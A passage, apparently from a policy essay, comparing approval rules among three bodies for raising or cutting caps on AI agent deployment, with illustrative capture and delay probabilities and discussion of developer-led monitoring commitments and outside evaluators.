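| Approvals required | Chance that improper control is enough to raise the cap | Chance that a justified increase fails because a body can't answer |
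|---|---|---|
| One body acting alone | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring two of the three bodies to agree protects better against capture than relying on a single body, and holds up fewer urgent requests. Requiring all three protects best against capture, but would often delay a hospital that urgently needed more capacity. The figures apply only if the bodies fail independently, which they wouldn't if one president appointed them all or if they all relied on the same model for advice.

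Current proposals leave most of this power with developers. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan, each developer would adopt common limits and commit not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a certain milestone. A similar condition could govern increases in a deployment cap, but a developer that judges its own progress could raise the cap whenever it decided it had met the milestone. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic promises to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how Anthropic divides its compute. They could expose a secret exemption from a cap, but would need a vote on the cap to prevent one.

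Lowering a cap needs a different rule, because agents could do more damage while one body waits for a second to approve. Any one of the three bodies could have the power to cut the cap immediately. But a government could abuse that power too, for example by shutting down an opposition party's agents the week before an election. An emergency cut could therefore apply equally to every customer and expire after three days unless a second body agreed to extend it.
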